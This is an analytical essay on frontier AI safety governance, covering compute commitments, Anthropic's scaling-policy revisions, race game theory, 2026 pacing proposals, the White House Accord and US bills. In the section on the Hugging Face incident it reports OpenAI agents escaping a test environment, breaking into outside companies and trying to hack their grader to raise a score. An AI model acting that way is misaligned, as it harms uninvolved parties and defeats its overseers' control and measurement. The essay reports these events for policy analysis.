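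To make a promised share of compute verifiable, a company has to specify what the percentage is a share of. It might promise that safety projects will receive at least 8 percent of all the chip-hours it uses for research each quarter. Employees could check that against the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips, even though it sounds less impressive than 20 percent of an undisclosed stock. The company would also have to say which projects count. Otherwise it could meet the target by relabelling training from human feedback as safety work, though such training also makes products better. Proposals that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety have the same problem.

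Publishing the accounts would let outsiders see the compute reserved for safety shrinking before researchers resign over it. In 2024 the public learned about the team's refused requests for compute only after the team had collapsed. Anthropic's estimate of the share of compute it used for safety in one week of July 2026 is a small step towards such accounts. The assessors who began working inside OpenAI in November 2026 could in principle check a similar figure there.

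Enforcing the promise is harder because the executives who turned down Superalignment's requests were also responsible for the projects competing with it. Sutskever's seat on the board gave the team some protection, but he lost that seat in November 2023. A board committee, a regulator or an outside funder with a contract could hold a company to its promise more reliably, as long as they could inspect its records and penalize it for falling short.

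The monitoring rule that OpenAI introduced in 2026 avoids some of these difficulties. Staff may not run certain training and tests on its most capable models without monitoring, so the compute used for monitoring grows with the activity it covers, and no safety team has to request that compute each quarter. OpenAI can still change the rule. The approach also suits tasks that accompany each run better than open-ended research, which isn't naturally tied to how much training a company does.

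### Separate teams and shared responsibility

Altman and Brockman's reply implied that safety staff do more good working alongside the people building models than in a separate team. Safety staff who work this way learn about a new model early, can test ideas on it, and are present when colleagues make decisions. A separate team may produce papers that product staff never use, or lead other employees to think safety isn't their job.

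The sycophantic ChatGPT update of 2025 supports this view, because closer links between safety researchers and launch staff might have prevented it. In 2026 OpenAI began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that the model was aligned. Safety staff who worked only on distant problems would have struggled to provide that evidence. However, the company made these changes only days after the July reorganisation became public, and after its AI agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. That incident is a more likely cause than the new reporting line.

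David Robinson's resignation in October 2026 is evidence against relying on integration alone. Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, which put him as close to product decisions as the integrated model requires. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he said the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, and the problem was the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This is one person's judgement, but Robinson's work gave him an unusually good view of the process. People whose job is to get a launch ready may find it hard to argue against it.

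The long-term researchers worked at a distance from OpenAI's products, but their research was useful for those products too. Fortune reported in August 2024 that people working on how to control future systems had developed some of the most effective methods for stopping current models from producing malware or instructions for biological weapons.

Nobody has compared otherwise similar companies that organise their safety staff differently, so these cases can only suggest what each arrangement is good for. Integration mainly helps with lag in practice. Reducing lag in knowledge requires research that may not help any product for years, and that research has a greater need for a protected team and budget. A company can have both arrangements, as OpenAI planned to in 2023, when it described Superalignment as an addition to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and other current models.

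## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Reserving compute for safety researchers guarantees them a resource regardless of what they achieve with it, whereas an if-then commitment makes further development depend on their results. Anthropic published the best-known if-then commitment in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

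The early versions grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American rules for biology laboratories. A model at ASL-2 might describe how to make a biological weapon, but no more usefully than a search engine. A model at ASL-3 could significantly help somebody with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. If a model reached ASL-3 before the stronger protections were ready, Anthropic had to weaken it, block some of its answers or keep it off the market.

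### A warning days before a launch

In February 2025, the weapons threshold conflicted with a launch date. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025), which also ran as a Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Dario Amodei, reports that senior safety staff warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, due out within days, might help people create bioweapons if it lacked the right safeguards. Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion, and competitors were rushing out their own models.

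The team that tests models for dangerous abilities was at a security conference in Santa Cruz. They worked from a hotel room with outside biosecurity consultants and offered to finish in 72 hours by going without sleep. Amodei replied that they would not do a good job that way and told them to take longer. After almost a week, they decided that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, a delay Amodei called "painful".

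Much of this account comes from Amodei, and a company can easily accept a short delay followed by a release. Still, the policy gave the safety team a recognised reason to interrupt a launch. OpenAI's expert testers had no such rule to invoke two months later, when they reported that the sycophantic update felt slightly off. Part of the problem at Anthropic was that a worrying result was likely to arrive late. Anthropic explained in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a model) that it ran its suite of safety evaluations once a model was fully trained.

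Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. Perrigo (2025), writing in Time, connected the new protections with the company's 2023 pledge to hold back certain models until it could constrain them. Anthropic had published its plans for the protections in October 2024. They had four layers:

- access controls, which adapt the safeguards to the customer
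- classifiers, which are AI models that check requests and answers for dangerous content as they pass
- slower monitoring, which examines the answers in more depth afterwards
- a procedure for patching newly discovered jailbreaks

Anthropic named the protections it would need and finished them before any model had clearly crossed the threshold that required them, which is the best evidence that the policy worked.

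### The bioweapons thresholds in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic's best models had passed the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the question was whether they had reached the higher one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still in force in December, defines both. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with something like an undergraduate science degree to produce and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, perhaps hundreds of such experts worldwide, and consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

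The first step is to test what the model can do. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had people attempt difficult research tasks with the model's help, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also kept making errors of judgement, such as citing barely relevant papers or treating small variations on existing work as new.

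Anthropic then has to decide what the results mean. The estimated time saving nearly doubled from one model to the next, while feasibility stayed low, and the policy sets no cutoff for either. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. It had reasoned similarly about Opus 5.5 in September. According to that model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), the company treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because it did not overcome several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", according to the *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) for that model.

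Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents closely, agreed about CB-2 but wanted to know what score would have triggered it. Unless Anthropic names a score in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether a model fell short of the threshold or Anthropic changed what it counts as the threshold. Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

The third step is to put the required safeguards in place. At CB-1, Anthropic must keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, the safeguards sent queries on some topics to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average but sometimes affected harmless requests. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company cut the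 biology blocks by about 85 percent in August to reduce such errors, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The percentage does not show how many of the requests that are no longer blocked were harmless.

Anthropic also tries to jailbreak its own filters. It built an automated system with the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

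The last step is the decision to release. Anthropic released the November model in two forms, described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strict biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. So in practice the weapons thresholds have mostly determined who can use a model for what, and have seldom prevented a release.

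Even a finding that Mythos 5.2 had crossed CB-2 might have changed little. For CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers about the most worrying threats. It had already released Opus 5.5 with what it called expanded biological safeguards. Only its recommendations for the whole industry include the stricter CB-2 standard that even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or do catastrophic harm with a stolen copy, and Anthropic does not promise to meet those recommendations alone.

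### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating its own plans from its recommendations. The table lists the main changes in each version. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with a promise to pause if safeguards were not ready |
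| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Kept the promise; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; replaced fixed tests with a general case that a model is far enough from a threshold |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security has to withstand |
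| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause regardless of rivals; added safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold; restricted full risk reports to a smaller group of employees |

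In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund called the February rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. According to Firstpost, Anthropic confirmed to Business Insider that it was giving up the commitment to pause, and blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

Two new kinds of document replaced the promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but says are not hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic also wrote that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the policy does not cover. In November 2026, it suspended the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei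 presented this as a voluntary step.

Anthropic's main stated reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. If one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic had also found the thresholds less clear than it expected, and the requirements for the highest safety levels almost impossible for one company to meet, according to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's announcement.

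The strength of the main argument depends on how close the rivals are. Suppose Anthropic would need six months to finish the safeguards for a dangerous ability. If a careless rival is two months behind, a pause delays the ability's arrival by two months, and the public then gets it from the rival, with weaker protections. If the nearest rival is a year behind, the pause delays the ability by the full six months.

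### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic kept a duty to delay in some of these cases. It makes three commitments in an appendix on competitors, which first appeared in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
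|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon | Clear evidence | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can show that the risk is contained | Strong evidence | Match or exceed the competitors' overall protection | Yes, as needed |
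| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to delay in the situation that worries people most, where several companies have highly capable models and at least one of them has weak safeguards. This situation may be common, given how few resources FAR.AI's researchers needed to break some frontier models' safeguards.

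OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies that also let them take rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

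The OpenAI and Anthropic clauses differ in what each company must do when it is unsure about its rivals. OpenAI needs evidence that a rival is unsafe before it can loosen its requirements, so they stay in place when it is unsure. Anthropic must delay only if it has evidence that its rivals are far behind or well protected, and can otherwise continue. Companies rarely know much about each other's unreleased models, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. OpenAI's clause is therefore stricter on paper, although OpenAI also decides for itself when the conditions are met.

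### Vague thresholds and self-assessment

It can be hard to tell whether a company has crossed a capability threshold, such as the one for automated AI research. One way to meet that threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. In the policy's example, a company in a normal year trains with 3 times as much compute and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. A year at twice that rate achieves two normal years of progress, a gain of 9² = 81 times.

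Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. At that factor, the gain in the example would be about 76 instead of 81. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

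On 9 November, Anthropic concluded in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it disclosed in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card covers a single model while the filing covers where the research is heading. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have counted Mythos 5.2 as meeting the threshold too. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its decision.

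Meeting this threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security projects and assess its models' alignment systematically. It must also obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model. Declaring the threshold met therefore had milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under a strict promise to pause, which may have made the declaration easier to publish. A rule with milder consequences can lead to more honest measurement, but it offers less protection when the results are bad.

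The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its mission. The board and the trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. So the same two people can judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough and whether the rule needs changing.

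Some provisions make it harder for them to abuse that position. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, and staff can report violations anonymously. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns. Departing OpenAI staff faced that kind of pressure in 2024. Outside reviewers can comment on the reports but cannot stop a release.

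### Rewriting the rules under pressure

Several of the revisions came just as a rule was about to constrain Anthropic. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a set of tests three days after the three-month limit, and the new version of the policy doubled the limit to six months. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard, eight days before it first applied the standard. On 10 February 2026 it reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the AI research threshold then in force, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

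Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It said that the three-month limit had led teams to test often instead of testing well, and that insiders were a smaller concern because a weapons-maker is more likely to jailbreak a public model than to steal a private one. Both explanations are plausible, and the three-day delay was trivial. But a company that finds the flaws in its rules mainly when they start to constrain it will have trouble persuading outsiders that it would have made the same changes without that pressure.

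Defenders of the revisions reply that the early thresholds were guesses. The 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. A year later, Anthropic concluded that these abilities, at the level it had specified, did not require ASL-3 protections. Sticking to the rule would have occupied safety staff with a problem that did not yet need them. This defence works well for misplaced thresholds but less well for the promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped because the disadvantages of keeping it alone had become too great and, in the company's view, doing so would not have made the world safer.

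The employee who led the rewrite defended it in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. A commenter on another copy of the post recalled Anthropic employees mentioning that they would revise the policy as they learned more, but never that it depended on what other companies did. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some now see no value in any AI company's safety promises.

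A fallback clause in a long policy document is a poor defence against people who relied on its main promise, especially if employees repeated the promise without the clause. Anthropic's stronger argument is that a policy nobody can follow protects nobody. If a single company could not reach the highest safety levels alone, the old policy would have ended in a rewrite or a violation anyway, probably at a more dangerous moment. But the promise could do some good without leading to a long pause. It gave staff who wanted to release the next model a reason to help finish its safeguards, and the ASL-3 protections were ready in time. Anthropic hopes the roadmaps will give staff the same incentive. They have produced some results, such as the automated jailbreak search, but no model has to wait if the company misses a goal.

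Anthropic believes its recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant frontier developers and decided which safety arguments were adequate. That would remove the competitive reason for abandoning a pause, and Anthropic would no longer judge its own models.

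## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI development

Just over three months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, it proposed that the leading companies work out how to slow down together. The idea, usually called pacing, gained support quickly over the summer of 2026. Pacing means limiting the rate of capability progress, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all endorsed it. Yet by early December no agreement between the companies and no American law limited how fast they could develop AI.

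### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed the underlying problem mathematically in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

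A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the cut gains the team esε/μ. It also costs the team ε/n, because its own system is now less safe in the cases where it wins. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

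s = μ/(ne), or at 1 if that is smaller.

More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then decides more of the race and risk-taking less.

If all teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by accepting a safety level of s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader therefore stays ahead as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so a leader with a narrow lead cannot be very cautious and still stay ahead.

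The table gives the average risk of disaster when μ and e are both 1. With these values, the average is the same whether teams know only their own capability or everyone's.

| Teams | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if teams know their own or everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

With two teams, halving enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50 percent to zero if they know neither team's capability, and from 67 to 42 percent if they know both. Adding another team can also lower the risk if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the eventual winner is likely to be more capable and can take more precautions and still win.

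The model has one race and one prize, whereas real companies release new AI systems every few months and can learn from each other's accidents. Its teams also cannot make agreements. The finding that knowledge is dangerous applies to knowledge of rivals' capabilities, and is little help in judging the value of knowing whether a rival has kept a promise. Publishing capability scores could make a race worse if companies cannot check each other's safety measures.

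### Two companies with a choice

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses a simpler model, the prisoner's dilemma, to describe the companies' position. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, companies A and B each choose to slow down or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
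| A races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

A gains 2 by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both slowed down. A regulator could change this with a penalty of 3 for racing. A company that raced would then get 5 if its rival slowed down and 0 if its rival raced, so each company would do better by slowing down whatever its rival did.

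Executives might also come to think that racing is dangerous even for the winner, so that racing while the rival slows down is worth only 5. Slowing down is now the best reply to a rival that slows, but racing is still the best reply to one that races. The companies then need a reason to trust each other more than they need a penalty, and inspections might be enough.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the first prominent call for a pause. In an open letter, it asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not pause. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The leading developers did not pause, and Musk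 launched his own AI company, xAI, that year.

Amodei's objection that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from is a good argument about alignment experiments. But the letter also called on developers to write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit, and to help policymakers build institutions for governing AI. Neither task required a model capable of deception. In 2026, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools for slowing down. People could have started on those tools in 2023, with or without a pause.

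### Anthropic and OpenAI in June

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. By then, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code, and they thought AI systems might eventually design their own successors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reports that they wanted a system for companies to verify that rivals around the world had slowed down. Without one, somebody could secretly use the slowdown to get ahead.

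OpenAI had published a different view the day before, arguing that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single company or interest group should decide the pace of AI progress. OpenAI had a point, since nobody elected the executives of either company. The position was also convenient, because it required nothing of OpenAI until governments acted.

Anthropic wanted governments involved too. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a full day to say hello. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, he called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that did badly.

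Within days, the US government took Anthropic's own best models off the market for twenty days because of a reported jailbreak that outside experts thought applied to every frontier model (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). A government with the power to block models can therefore block one company's models for a weakness that all companies' models share. When Amodei returned to the subject in November, he asked for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

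### What the employees asked for

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatories by September. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, Amodei, and both former leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The statement's only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It doesn't ask any company to slow down, and it doesn't propose a speed, a date or a test for when slowing should begin. Supporters of a long pause and people who only want the option of one could both sign it, which helps explain why so many senior people did.

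Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that humanity had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Ilya Sutskever thought pacing would work only if it was international and warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

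The signatures are good evidence that worry about the pace is common among people who build frontier models, including people with a lot to lose financially from a slowdown, but weaker evidence that the signatories would accept any particular limit. In terms of the payoff table, the statement shows each company that people at the others would also prefer to slow down together, which Schulman gave as a reason for signing. It doesn't provide a way to check whether the other companies have slowed down.

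### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, and they broke into at least two outside companies, the AI model host Hugging Face and the cloud computing firm Modal Labs. Altman told interviewers that this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. He also said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to strengthen its defences.

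The incident did little economic damage, and nobody was hurt. Amodei still gave it as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow down, along with the growing use of AI to build AI. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote this in September 2026, which puts the deadline for his forecast between March and September 2027.

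Amodei also urged other companies to act as if the incident had happened to them. He had good reason to, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their own cases of models reaching outside systems during tests. But part of the failure was a lag in safety practice. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. A slower schedule gives a company more time to act on such warnings but doesn't ensure that its executives will do so.

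### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. It proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

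For the second step, Amodei prefers checkpoints based on what a model can do. For example, if a model can break out of the closed environments that developers commonly use for testing, its developer would have to get certain alignment properties certified before releasing it. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks limits on training compute or on the use of AI inside companies would be easier to game.

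He is right that compute limits leave gaps. In the example year from Anthropic's scaling policy, algorithms become three times as efficient, so a company with frozen compute could still achieve a threefold gain. But checkpoints depend on judgements that are already proving hard to make. Anthropic and its outside evaluators struggled to decide whether the company had crossed its own threshold for automated research, and nobody yet knows how to certify that a model is aligned. Lifland, who prefers compute limits for this reason, has the better case for the next year or two because officials can at least count chips, even if a cap on chips slows progress less than it appears to.

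The essay lists four possible agreements with China, in order of difficulty:

- a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which Amodei thinks feasible
- testing before release through a global standards body, which would be hard to enforce
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War treaties that limited nuclear missiles, which he thinks only just possible
- a full pause, which he considers unlikely any time soon

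Until such agreements exist, American companies can slow down without falling behind only for as long as their lead over Chinese companies lasts. Amodei therefore wants to keep that lead as large as possible by denying China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. This may conflict with the aim of reaching agreements, since a government trying to hold China back will have a harder time persuading it to cooperate.

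By that evening, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had publicly agreed with the call to slow down, and Microsoft's chief executive joined them over the weekend. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down. Parekh thought Huang was right, and noted that the US and Chinese governments both left the decision to the companies.

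Endorsing a coordinated slowdown in principle committed the executives to little, because each could wait for somebody else to organise it. Altman did say later in September that OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The same week, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.) The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

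- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord raises the possibility of turning these measures into law later, but it creates no legal requirement now. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

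A company could follow all four layers of the accord and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. The accord could improve safety practice somewhat. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed warnings from staff, and a board committee with direct access to the auditors would make such warnings harder to dismiss. But a signatory that ignores the accord risks only embarrassment, and each company can largely decide for itself which controls are adequate.

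The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, according to Basu. Days later, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). This set back Amodei's third step and the international effort that the employees had requested.

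### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down together also risk violating the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court might see this as an agreement between competitors to withhold better products from customers.

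Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Agreements about the pace of research can also be illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. The case also shows a risk in exempting such agreements from antitrust law, because the carmakers' pact allegedly slowed down safety technology.

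Antitrust law allows a company to slow down by itself, and it allows companies to jointly ask Congress to regulate them. Agreeing on safety tests carries less legal risk than agreeing on release dates, so the meetings planned under the accord are probably lawful if the companies discuss only standards. For stronger agreements, Amodei's essay suggests government mediation and an antitrust waiver. The Defense Production Act already gives companies some antitrust protection when they join government-sponsored voluntary agreements, but Congress designed it to secure supplies, and using it to slow an industry would be new.

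### Proposals in Congress

A law that applied to every company would avoid the antitrust problem and provide the penalty missing from the payoff table. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they would limit the pace of development.

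Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would slow companies mainly when the government used its blocking power. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would slow releases more than research, because a company waiting for approval could still use the model internally to help build the next one.

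Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government directly limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it passed into law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, ten months after the end of the period in which Amodei fears a swarm could take over much of the internet. Amodei has since proposed a narrower speed limit that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future frontier models.

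### Pausing first

Lifland and the AI Futures Project think that pacing within the United States does not go far enough. They want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

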